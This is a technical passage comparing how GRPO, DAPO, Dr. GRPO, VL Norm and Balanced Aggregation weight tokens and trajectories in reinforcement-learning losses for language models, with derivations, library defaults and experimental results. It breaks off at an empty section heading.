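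DAPO's published formula divides by the number of tokens in one group, so every prompt has the same total weight. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole mini-batch instead gives every token equal weight across groups, so prompts whose answers contain more tokens in total get more weight. Of the two groups compared earlier, with 32,000 and 8,000 tokens, the first gets half the weight under a group denominator and 80% under a mini-batch denominator. If harder problems produce longer answers, the mini-batch version gives those problems more weight. It is also closer than DAPO's own formula to the principle that patterns should count equally wherever they occur.

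The micro-batch version causes the most trouble because it can unintentionally bring back unequal weights. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, the documentation for another training library, gives an example with 16 tokens, 10 in one micro-batch and 6 in the other. Averaging over all 16 gives each token a weight of 1/16, or 0.063. Averaging within each micro-batch and then taking the mean of the two results gives the first ten tokens a weight of 1/20, or 0.05, and the last six a weight of 1/12, or 0.083.

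In general, with $M$ micro-batches, a token in micro-batch $m$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{M\,N_m}$$

where $N_m$ is the number of tokens in that micro-batch. The weights are equal only if all micro-batches have the same number of tokens. For the four attempts at the bug, they depend on which attempts happen to end up together (again in units of $10^{-5}$):

| Trajectory | Tokens | All four in one average | Short attempts in one micro-batch, long ones in the other | Successes in one micro-batch, failures in the other | One attempt per micro-batch |
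|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 3,000 | 3.13 | 8.33 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| Long success | 12,000 | 3.13 | 1.92 | 3.33 | 2.08 |
| Short failure | 3,000 | 3.13 | 8.33 | 2.94 | 8.33 |
| Long failure | 14,000 | 3.13 | 1.92 | 2.94 | 1.79 |

When the two short attempts share a micro-batch of 6,000 tokens and the two long ones share another of 26,000, a token in a short attempt counts 4.3 times as much as a token in a long one. With one attempt per micro-batch, the last column is identical to per-trajectory averaging. This is likely with long agent episodes, because memory may hold only one at a time. A researcher could then select per-token averaging to replace per-trajectory averaging and unknowingly still train with the latter.

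The remedy is to count the tokens in the whole mini-batch first. NVIDIA's library passes this count to the loss function, which divides each micro-batch's sum by it. The library then adds up the results. *MetaOPD* (2026), a paper on distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher, describes the same precaution. Its code sums the losses over all micro-batches and processors before dividing by the token count for the full 32 examples.

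Averaging micro-batches separately is harmless if the formula specifies it. In *ForkGRPO* (2026), a method for models that generate text by diffusion, each processor handles one prompt at a time, with all of that prompt's responses. The code divides by the number of newly generated tokens for the prompt before combining the results, so the denominator covers exactly one group. Some responses start with tokens copied from another response, which the count excludes.

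### Defaults in four training libraries

Three of the four libraries below use per-token averaging by default. The fourth is SWIFT, whose page on loss types lists the options without naming a default. The entry for TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, is based on *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*. The entry for TRL, Hugging Face's library, is based on its documentation from around version 1.6.

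| Library | Default | Tokens in the denominator for per-token averaging | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | `token-mean` | the global batch, if the caller supplies the count | `seq-mean-token-mean` (per trajectory), `seq-mean-token-sum` and `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` (constant divisor) |
| TRL (Hugging Face) | `dapo` | the whole accumulated batch | `bnpo` (per token, local batch), `grpo` (per trajectory), `dr_grpo` (constant divisor) |
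| SWIFT | not named | `dapo`: the batches on all processors; `bnpo`: one batch | `grpo` (per trajectory), `dr_grpo` (constant divisor) |
| TorchRL (PyTorch) | `token_mean` | the tokens passed in one call | `prompt_mean` (per trajectory), `none` (the user's own rule) |

The names of these settings can be misleading. TorchRL's `prompt_mean` averages over the tokens in each attempt and then over attempts, so attempts get equal weight, but prompts do only if they have the same number of attempts. Hugging Face's documentation gives DAPO's formula with its group denominator, but the `dapo` setting divides by the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch. The `bnpo` setting uses only the local batch. The documentation says that its results "may slightly vary" with the local batch size, and that with one trajectory per device the loss is the same as GRPO's.

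In verl, the loss function receives one micro-batch at a time. If the caller supplies no token count, the function uses that micro-batch's own count, or stops with an error when several processors share the work. Older code had no such check. nano-verl's *Recipe*, a copy of the DAPO instructions in a fork of verl, describes `token-mean` as an average over the mini-batch, but the code below that description averages whatever tokens it receives. To tell how much long trajectories counted in a run with code like this, one needs to know not only the name of the setting but also the size of the micro-batches and how the code combined them.

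## The case for dividing by a constant

Per-trajectory and per-token averaging both divide by lengths that vary from sample to sample. Liu and colleagues, who published Dr. GRPO in March 2025, the same month as *DAPO*, argue that the divisor should not depend on a trajectory's length. Training aims to raise the model's expected reward. In the gradient of expected reward, each attempt contributes its advantage times the sum of its token scores, with no division by the attempt's length. Dr. GRPO therefore adds up the token losses and divides by a constant. "One attempt, one vote" doesn't specify whether an attempt's vote is the sum or the mean of its token scores, but this derivation shows that it should be the sum.

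### The gradient of expected reward

For a single prompt $q$, the expected reward is a sum over every trajectory $o$ that the model could write, with each reward $R(o)$ weighted by the trajectory's probability:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)$$

Changing the parameters changes how likely a trajectory is but not what reward it would get, so only the probabilities need differentiating. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

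$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\mathbb{E}[R\,S],\qquad S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the token scores. A longer trajectory has more terms in its sum because the model chose more tokens. To estimate the expectation, training samples $G$ attempts and averages $R_iS_i$ over them. Dividing every $R_iS_i$ by the same constant only rescales this estimate, but dividing each one by its own $T_i$ changes the quantity being estimated.

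GRPO also subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the derivation has to allow for that. For any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the trajectory,

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,S]=b\sum_o\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1, so the model can't make all of them more likely at once, and equal pushes on all trajectories cancel on average. Subtracting $b$ therefore doesn't change the estimate's expectation, and a well-chosen $b$ makes the estimate less noisy.

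The group mean doesn't quite meet the condition, because it includes the trajectory's own reward. This is harmless, because it only multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$ (three quarters in a group of four) and doesn't change its direction. Liu and colleagues show that multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the advantage of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older method that compares each trajectory's reward with the mean reward of the others.

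All this holds for the first update after sampling. On later updates, token-level importance ratios and clipping make the gradient approximate under every rule.

### What dividing by length optimizes

The identity $\mathbb{E}[fS]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f]$ holds for any quantity $f$ that depends only on the trajectory, so it also shows what the original GRPO rule does. Leave aside clipping and the standard deviation, and suppose the baseline $b$ stays fixed. Per-trajectory averaging then follows

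$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{T}\,S\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{T}\Big]=\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R}{T}\Big]-b\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\Big]\Big)$$

*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) analyses this expression in detail. The first term favours short successes, while the second favours long trajectories whether or not they succeed and gets stronger as $b$ rises. Changing the baseline now changes the direction of the expected update.

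For the four attempts at the bug, with $b$ equal to the success rate of 0.5, the objective assigns these values:

| Attempt | Tokens | $R-b$ | $(R-b)/T$, in units of $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 3,000 | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| Long success | 12,000 | +0.5 | +4.2 |
| Long failure | 14,000 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| Short failure | 3,000 | −0.5 | −16.7 |

Every success still ranks above every failure, but changing a trajectory's length can raise its value more than fixing the bug does. Turning the long failure into the long success raises the value by 7.7. Shortening the long success to 3,000 tokens raises it by 12.5, although the bug is fixed either way, and lengthening the short failure to 14,000 tokens raises it by 13.1, although the bug remains unfixed.

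Hardly anyone would choose such a reward. A developer who wants short answers can add a length penalty to the reward, set its size, and apply it to failures as well.

In real training, the baseline changes with the success rate as the model learns. Schwab shows that the expected update is then generally not the gradient of any function, so training has no single objective. One way to restore an objective is to weight each reward by $1/T$ when computing the baseline. The update then raises $\mathbb{E}[R/T]/\mathbb{E}[1/T]$, a kind of success rate in which a 3,000-token attempt counts four times as much as a 12,000-token one.

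A biased update direction can still increase expected reward. Dividing by length changes the direction of the expected update only when lengths vary among the successes or among the failures. If all successes had one length and all failures had another, it would change only the update's size, however far apart the two lengths were.

Schwab gives an example in which such variation makes the model worse. The model succeeds in one step with probability 0.1, succeeds in 100 steps with probability 0.8, and fails in 100 steps with probability 0.1. With a baseline of 0.9, the advantage divided by length is 0.1 for the quick success, 0.001 for the slow success and −0.009 for the failure. The expected update raises the logit of the quick success and lowers the other two, but it lowers the slow success's logit almost four times as much as the failure's. Some of the slow success's probability therefore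 moves to the failure, and the overall success rate falls.

At these probabilities, the example works only if the slow success is at least 33 times as long as the quick one. Schwab also checked a grid of 1,176 combinations of the three probabilities. He found no reversals at length ratios up to 10, three at a ratio of 20, and 156 at a ratio of 100. These counts are weak evidence of how often reversals happen in practice, and the result also depends on how an update spreads through the parameters. If the model could set each outcome's probability independently, a natural-gradient step, which measures distance between distributions instead of between parameters, would never lower the success rate here. That guarantee doesn't apply to a language model, because it shares its parameters across all outcomes.

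Schwab also ran training in a small artificial environment, and the result complicates the case for a constant. One route finishes in a single step and always gets the full reward. The others take 50 to 150 steps and often get less. Both updates started from an average reward of 0.855. After 512 attempts, the update without length division had reached 0.876, while the length-divided update had slipped to 0.851. After 8,192 attempts, the length-divided update was ahead, at 0.971 compared with 0.955. Halving or doubling the learning rate didn't change this pattern. The preference for short routes probably did no harm in the end because the shortest route was also one of the best. An unbiased update follows the direction that improves the current model most steeply, but that isn't necessarily the fastest way to a good model.

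### Dividing by the group's token count

Within a group, per-token averaging and a constant divisor produce gradients that point in the same direction. The two methods differ only in how they weight groups relative to each other. For two groups with the same number of answers, one averaging 1,000 tokens per answer and the other 8,000, DAPO's written formula gives a token in the first group eight times the weight of a token in the second.

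The formula in *DAPO* therefore maximizes something close to expected reward, with each prompt weighted by the inverse of the average length of its answers. If harder problems need longer answers, they get less weight than easier ones. This skews the weighting between prompts, which is a milder distortion than favoring a long failure over a short one.

A slight preference between answers to the same prompt also remains, because each attempt's length counts toward the group total. In the bug-fixing example, the three attempts other than the long success total 20,000 tokens. If the fourth succeeds in 12,000 tokens, each token in the group gets a weight of 1/32,000. If it succeeds in 3,000, each gets 1/23,000, which is 1.39 times as much. Per-trajectory averaging would give the tokens of the shorter success four times as much. With 15 other attempts averaging 8,000 tokens, the ratio under per-token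 averaging falls to 1.07.

It falls further if the code pools tokens over a whole mini-batch, as several libraries do. The total then includes hundreds of attempts, so no single attempt changes it much, and all prompts in the mini-batch share one divisor. Pooled per-token averaging is nearly the same as dividing by a constant, except that the total changes as the model's answers get longer or shorter over training. Someone persuaded by the derivation has good reason to abandon per-trajectory averaging, but little reason to switch from well-pooled per-token averaging to Dr. GRPO's divisor.

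### How the size of the constant matters

Liu and colleagues suggest the generation budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may write, as the constant. Its size acts like a learning rate in plain gradient descent and mostly cancels in AdamW, the usual optimizer. For each parameter, AdamW moves by the learning rate times

$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of past gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by the same factor multiplies $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equally, so the ratio stays the same if $\epsilon$ is negligible. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a factor applied to the rewards, which scales the gradient in the same way.

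The constant doesn't always cancel under Adam. PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$. For a parameter whose gradients are around $10^{-7}$, the smaller value shortens the step by about 9%, while the larger one shortens it by 99%. Dividing by a large token budget shrinks the gradients, which makes this problem more likely. The cancellation also fails if the loss includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model and the constant doesn't divide that penalty too, because a larger constant then makes the penalty stronger relative to the rest of the loss.

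Gradient-norm clipping, which is separate from the clipping of importance ratios, is another exception. Many training programs cap the norm of the whole gradient vector, often at 1. Suppose the gradient has a norm of 0.2 with a constant of 16,000. With a constant of 1, which is what verl's "seq-mean-token-sum" amounts to, the norm would be 3,200 and clipping would shrink it to 1. If this happens at every step, every batch's gradient ends up with the same norm, however long the attempts are and however strong the signal is, so the code is in effect again dividing by a number that depends on the sample.

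AdamW cancels out a scaling of the loss only if the scale is the same for every batch. Its running averages cover many batches, so a batch that gets twice the weight of its neighbours still moves the model further. Dividing by a constant avoids the uneven weighting that a changing divisor causes.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Each side calls the other's rule biased, but they often mean different things by the word. Huang and colleagues mean unequal weights, both the sign-length coupling under per-token averaging and the smaller token weights that per-trajectory averaging gives long responses. Liu and colleagues call their method unbiased in the statistical sense, meaning that the average update over many samples points along the gradient of expected reward.

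A rule can be biased in one sense but not the other. The table assumes that the update is the first after sampling and that advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| | Per-trajectory averaging | Per-token averaging within a group | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative weight balance in each group | yes | only if length and advantage are uncorrelated | only if length and advantage are uncorrelated |
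| Expected update for one prompt follows the gradient of expected reward | not in general | nearly, and more closely in larger groups | yes |
| Prompts count as they do in the expected reward | no, those with short answers count more | no, those with short answers count more | yes |

The length-weighted sum of −2,000 for the four attempts at the bug comes entirely from the last 2,000 tokens of the long failure, after every other attempt has ended. For the first 3,000 tokens, all four attempts are running, and their advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 cancel at each position. From there to token 12,000, only the long success and the long failure are still running, and their advantages also cancel.

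With per-trajectory averaging, by contrast, the weights sum to zero over the whole group, but at each of the first 12,000 positions the positive weights exceed the negative ones by 0.3 (in units of $10^{-5}$). The last 2,000 tokens of the long failure make up the difference. Fontana and colleagues point out that this affects openings that all attempts share. If all four attempts begin by listing the same files, the group provides no evidence about whether that helps. Equal token weights give the opening no net push, but dividing by length does, and short successes disproportionately influence its direction. The push may be small in practice, since an opening that every attempt shares is usually one the model was almost certain to write.

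The leftover negative weight under a constant divisor doesn't bias the expected gradient, because scores average to zero. Suppose the long failure can no longer succeed by token 12,000, and the model later chooses between two words with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Both lead to failure, so the advantage is −1 either way. When the model samples the first word, the update lowers that word's logit by 0.2. When it samples the second, the update raises the first word's logit by 0.8. On average that is $-0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0$. Another 10,000 tokens like this wouldn't change the expected update.

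Huang and colleagues' loss curves fit this account. On the first update, the loss depends only on the weights and advantages, not the scores, so it can be far from zero even when the expected gradient is exactly right. Fontana and colleagues warn more generally that the loss in these methods doesn't indicate whether the model is improving.

The cancellation holds only on average, but a training step uses one sample, so the random pushes from those 10,000 pointless tokens don't sum to zero in a single batch. Defenders of equal trajectory weights can fairly say that this noise was their concern all along. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making gradients noisier, and He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, derive higher relative noise for a constant divisor than for per-trajectory averaging. Lambert writes that practitioners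 often prefer whichever rule is most numerically stable or gives the least variable loss, which is a different test from unbiasedness.

Repeated updates on the same batch make the noise worse, because a second pass over the same attempts pushes the same tokens in the same direction again. Fresh samples would bring different random pushes, which would average out.

Clipping can break the cancellation even on average. In the two-word example, suppose earlier updates have moved the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.85 and 0.15. Without clipping, samples of the first word contribute −0.1275 to its logit and samples of the second contribute +0.1275. But the second word's importance ratio is now 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, which is below the lower limit of 0.8, so clipping removes its gradient and leaves only the −0.1275. Tokens in a doomed attempt now have a net effect that grows with their number.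 Clipping also doesn't reliably stop the drift that causes this. Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW's momentum keeps moving the parameters in the same direction after the clipped gradient has fallen to zero.

An experiment by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues suggests that such effects are large enough to see. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with randomly assigned rewards. Random rewards carry no information, so the true gradient is zero. RLOO and a related method called REBEL left performance unchanged, as theory predicts. PPO and GRPO changed it, which Oertell and colleagues attribute to clipping and normalization. Clipping seems the likelier cause. A random reward is as likely to be high for a short answer as for a long one, so dividing by length still gives an expected gradient of zero on the first update.

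Hu and colleagues judged their per-token run no longer trainable, even though the per-token rule is close to statistically unbiased when pooled over a batch. Their method also learns from attempts written by slightly older versions of the model, so noise and clipping can have a larger effect. According to Schwab, they describe dividing by length as a practical approximation to an objective without that division. They give up some accuracy in the update direction to get a steadier run, but don't dispute the derivation.

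### Shorter wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiments

PPO's objective sums over tokens and has no length divisor, but Liu and colleagues found one in the PPO loss of all five open-source projects they checked: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The practice is older than GRPO. They guess that it came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a block divides by a constant. The same line of code, applied to answers of varying length, divides by each answer's length. Their fix replaces the token count in that line with the generation budget.

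Researchers had earlier reported that answers grow longer as models learn to reason. Some had used PPO, which should be free of the problem, but their code also divided by length, so the divisor can't be ruled out as a cause of their results.

The main experiment compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. Liu and colleagues trained it on MATH questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. At first, reward and answer length rose together under both methods. After the reward levelled off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with about the same accuracy. In a second comparison, on a Llama-3.2-3B model, reward and length both rose under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO again limited the growth in length.

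The evidence supports the claim that dividing by a constant saves tokens, but not that it improves mathematical performance. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems, which was the best result for its size at the time. But the rival models differed in training data and prompt format as well as in method. Without a matching GRPO run, the result shows that Dr. GRPO works but doesn't establish that it outperforms GRPO.

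The derivation also doesn't show that dividing by length should make answers longer on average. The objective $(R-b)/T$ favours longer wrong answers but shorter correct ones. When the baseline $b$ equals the success rate $p$, successes and failures have the same total weight, $p(1-p)$, before the division by length, so the derivation doesn't show which tendency is stronger.

Liu and colleagues' appendix contains relevant numbers, though they collected them for another purpose. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base using large-scale GRPO. They report response lengths in characters.

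| | Before training | After training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the divisor had been shortening correct answers and lengthening wrong ones, the ratio of wrong-answer length to correct-answer length should have risen during training. It went from 1.67 to 1.65. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in length to harder questions, which produce both more mistakes and longer answers. The comparison is rough because it leaves out answers that hit the length limit, many of which were probably wrong, and because training also changed which questions the model got wrong. Still, it gives no sign that the divisor was the main reason R1-Zero's answers grew.

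### Two changes in one comparison

Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and both published comparisons make the two changes together. Any difference between the curves could come from either change.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every group with mixed results a root mean square of 1. Without it, the figure is 0.5 for a group with eight successes in 16 and 0.24 for a group with one. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, so removing it changes how far the model moves on each prompt. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, thus roughly halves the influence of the hardest questions relative to those the model gets right half the time. The model probably writes most of its long wrong answers on the hardest questions, so changing their influence could change the length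 of wrong answers even if the length divisor stayed in place.

Guides for practitioners still tend to present removing the two divisions as a single fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, credits Dr. GRPO with preventing extra length from diluting the penalty on a wrong answer. The derivation supports this claim, but the experiment can't isolate the effect. Separating the effects would take four runs of the same model: one with both divisions, one with neither, and one with each alone.

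## The case for intermediate rules

Per-trajectory averaging dilutes the signal from long attempts, while the other two rules let long attempts dominate an update and upset the balance between successes and failures. Several researchers therefore propose mixtures of these rules, which differ on whether a token in a long success should count for less than a token in a short one.

### VL Norm: weighting attempts by their noise

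He et al. derive their rule from the noise in the gradient. They first called it Delta L Normalization and now call it VL Norm, for "variance-reduced length-dependent normalization". Let $g_i$ be the advantage of trajectory $i$ times the sum of its token scores. Every aggregation rule computes a weighted sum $\sum_i x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is the weight on each token of trajectory $i$.

A longer trajectory has more terms in its sum, so its $g_i$ is noisier. If the terms are uncorrelated and each has variance $V$, the variance of $g_i$ is $V\,T_i$. To check this, He et al. sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and measured the squared distance between each answer's gradient and the average gradient, using some of the weights in the last layer. This distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. They saw the same pattern for other questions and in a middle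 layer.

They then look for the weights that give the least noise for a fixed total, which means minimizing $V\sum_i T_i x_i^2$ subject to $\sum_i x_i = 1/M$, where $M$ is a constant such as the token budget. At the minimum, $T_i x_i$ is the same for every trajectory, so $x_i$ is proportional to $1/T_i$. He and colleagues add an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to soften this:

$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}T_j^{-\alpha}}$$

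Setting $\alpha=1$ minimizes the noise, and $\alpha=0$ gives the constant divisor. The table shows what their analysis attributes to each rule. Relative noise is the standard deviation of the update divided by the size of its mean, in the same units for all four rules.

| Rule | Expected update, as a multiple of the true gradient | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| Per-trajectory averaging | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}$ | $1\big/\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}$ |
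| Per-token averaging | $G\big/\sum_i T_i$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}\,\big/\,G$ |
| Constant divisor | $1/M$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}\,\big/\,G$ |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | $1/M$ | $1\big/\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}$ |

For the four attempts at the bug, which have 3,000, 12,000, 3,000 and 14,000 tokens, the relative noise is 34.9 under per-trajectory averaging and VL Norm and 44.7 under the other two rules. That 28% increase in noise means 64% more variance, so a run with a constant divisor would need 64% more groups per update to be equally steady. The difference comes entirely from the unequal lengths. If every attempt had the same length, dividing by it would shrink the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) also points out. That paper proves a bound on gradient variance but says the bound doesn't cover token averaging with variable lengths or GRPO's group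 baseline, so He and colleagues' figures still depend on their simplifying assumptions.

The bias that He et al. attribute to the first two rules is the multiple in the middle column. It shrinks as answers get longer during training, which makes later updates smaller, but an Adam-type optimizer would largely cancel such a slow change of scale. He et al. don't discuss the more serious bias, which is in the direction of the update.

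The claim that VL Norm is unbiased has the same gap. It would be correct if every $g_i$ had the same expected value whatever its length. But the model samples an attempt's length along with its content. Short answers to a question may be mostly lucky guesses and long ones mostly careful work, in which case their gradients have different expected values. Schwab's analysis applies here, because weights that depend on an attempt's own length generally change the direction of the expected update.

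VL Norm with $\alpha=1$ gives the attempts in a group the same relative weights as per-trajectory averaging and changes only the balance between prompts. If each prompt's answers all have one length, VL Norm weights tokens equally across prompts, whereas per-trajectory averaging gives more weight to tokens from prompts with short answers. The rule therefore works like a constant divisor between prompts and like the original GRPO rule within each prompt, where it also favours short successes.

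The formula normalizes over one group, but the paper's sample code normalizes over all the samples it receives. If the code receives a whole mini-batch (320 answers in these experiments), the rule with $\alpha=1$ is per-trajectory averaging multiplied by one number per batch.

### The VL Norm experiments

He and colleagues compared the rules on mathematics problems and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each score is the percentage of correct answers at a run's best checkpoint, averaged over eight attempts per question. Runs in the "constant divisor" column still divide advantages by the standard deviation. Those in the next column use the full Dr. GRPO method, which omits that division.

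| Task, model size, token limit | Per-trajectory | Per-token | Constant divisor | Full Dr. GRPO | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3B, 3,072 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 | **84.7** |
| CountDown, 3B, 8,192 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | **89.8** |
| CountDown, 7B, 3,072 | **82.7** | 80.4 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 3,072 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.6 | **51.7** |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 50.3 | **51.0** |
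| Mathematics, 7B, 3,072 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 | **59.2** |

These runs include three of the four combinations needed to separate Dr. GRPO's two changes. Replacing the length divisor with a constant lowered CountDown scores by 3 to 5.5 points and changed mathematics scores by at most a point. Removing the standard deviation as well had no consistent effect. CountDown answers often ran past the token limit, and He and colleagues think these answers dominated the gradient. Entropy also spiked on this task under per-token averaging and both constant-divisor variants, often with a sudden drop in accuracy. They saw no clear difference in entropy on mathematics.

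VL Norm has the best score in five of the six rows, but its advantage over per-trajectory averaging is hard to explain by a difference in noise. He and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ on CountDown, and at that setting their analysis gives the two rules the same relative noise. The gain of 3.6 points in the first row must therefore come from the weighting between prompts, the scale of the updates or chance. The comparison slightly favours VL Norm because it used $\alpha=0.75$ on mathematics. At the 3,072-token limit, $\alpha=1$ gives 50.6% for the 3B model, just below per-trajectory averaging, and $\alpha=0.75$ gives 79.7% for the 7B model on CountDown, below both GRPO and DAPO averaging.

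The largest gain came from adding VL Norm to the full DAPO system on CountDown. The original DAPO reached 86.6% after 1,000 steps. With VL Norm, it reached that score after 375 steps and peaked at 91.3%. DAPO's two measures against overlong answers didn't help in this setting, so the new weights may have fixed a problem that those measures didn't.

### Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues object to a different part of the simple rules. They want successes and failures to balance, as they do under per-trajectory averaging, but they see no reason to give a long success and a short one equal shares. Their rule, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately within the successes and within the failures, and then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of trajectories on each side. With $k$ successes containing $N_+$ tokens and $G-k$ failures containing $N_-$ tokens,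 it maximizes

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}\;+\;\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{failures}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is the clipped objective for one token. In the bug-fixing example, the successes have 15,000 tokens and the failures 17,000. Every token in a success gets a weight of $0.5/15{,}000$, or 3.33 in units of $10^{-5}$, and every token in a failure gets $0.5/17{,}000$, or 2.94. Each side has exactly half the total weight. Within the successes, the long attempt has 40% of the group's weight and the short one 10%, because their tokens count equally.

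For graded rewards, counting trajectories isn't enough to balance the two sides. Huang and colleagues give a version that instead scales each side by its total advantage, but they tested only the version for rewards of 0 and 1.

How much the rule departs from per-trajectory averaging depends on how many successes share the divisor. If a group has one success, each of that success's tokens gets weight $1/(G\,T_i)$, as in the original GRPO rule. With two successes, as in the example, shortening the long one from 12,000 to 3,000 tokens would multiply the weight on every success token by 2.5. With eight successes, seven of them averaging 8,000 tokens, shortening the eighth by the same amount would multiply the weight by only 1.15. Long successes are therefore still diluted on the hardest prompts, where successes are rare.

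All the experiments used the DAPO algorithm and changed only its averaging rule. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 8,192, each on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. Every run had 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and groups of 16 responses. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in coding.

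| Data and model | Peak, per-trajectory | Peak, per-token | Peak, balanced | Last step, per-trajectory | Last step, per-token | Last step, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.78 | 35.95 | **36.34** | **34.46** | 33.64 | 34.24 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | **49.47** | 48.76 | 49.28 | 44.81 | 43.60 | **46.95** |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.05 | **35.39** | 34.23 | 31.72 | 32.92 | **33.19** |
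| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.12 | 48.42 | **48.79** | 46.14 | 43.49 | **46.40** |

Balanced Aggregation wins five of the eight comparisons. Its peak accuracy, averaged over the four settings, is 42.2%, practically tied with per-token averaging at 42.1% and per-trajectory averaging at 41.9%. The gap is larger at the end of training, when Balanced Aggregation averages 40.2%, against 38.4% for per-token and 39.3% for per-trajectory averaging. Huang and colleagues also report how often at least one of eight answers is correct. Balanced Aggregation again wins five of eight comparisons, but it comes last at the final step with Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris.

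The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that the balanced rule loses less accuracy late in training. Someone who keeps the best checkpoint would gain almost nothing from using the balanced rule. Final-step scores are also noisy because accuracy fluctuates in the later stages, and more than half of the balanced rule's average lead over per-trajectory averaging comes from its 2-point lead on DAPO-17k with Qwen3-1.7B.

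### When each simple rule should do better

Huang and colleagues explain their results by how much lengths vary overall and how much longer failures are than successes. If lengths vary a lot but successes and failures have similar average lengths, per-token averaging should work better, since it doesn't dilute long answers and successes and failures stay nearly balanced. If lengths vary little but failures are clearly longer, per-trajectory averaging should work better. They report that per-token averaging worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had more variation and a smaller gap, and that per-trajectory averaging worked better for Qwen3-1.7B, which had less variation and a larger gap.

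This explanation is plausible, but the results fit it only loosely. Per-token averaging had the higher peak for both models on Polaris, and per-trajectory averaging had the higher final score for both on DAPO-17k. Across the four settings, per-token averaging had the higher peak in three and the lower final score in three, so the stage of training predicts which method does better about as well as the model does. The two models also differ in size, length limit and initial ability. A better test would use one model and vary the spread of its answer lengths or the gap between successes and failures.

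He and colleagues' noise formula gives a different prediction. By that formula, more variation in length makes per-token averaging noisier relative to per-trajectory averaging, which should favour per-trajectory averaging. Both arguments can be partly right, since long answers can carry more noise and more useful information. The formulas don't determine which effect is larger on a given task.

### Loss curves and the choice of baseline

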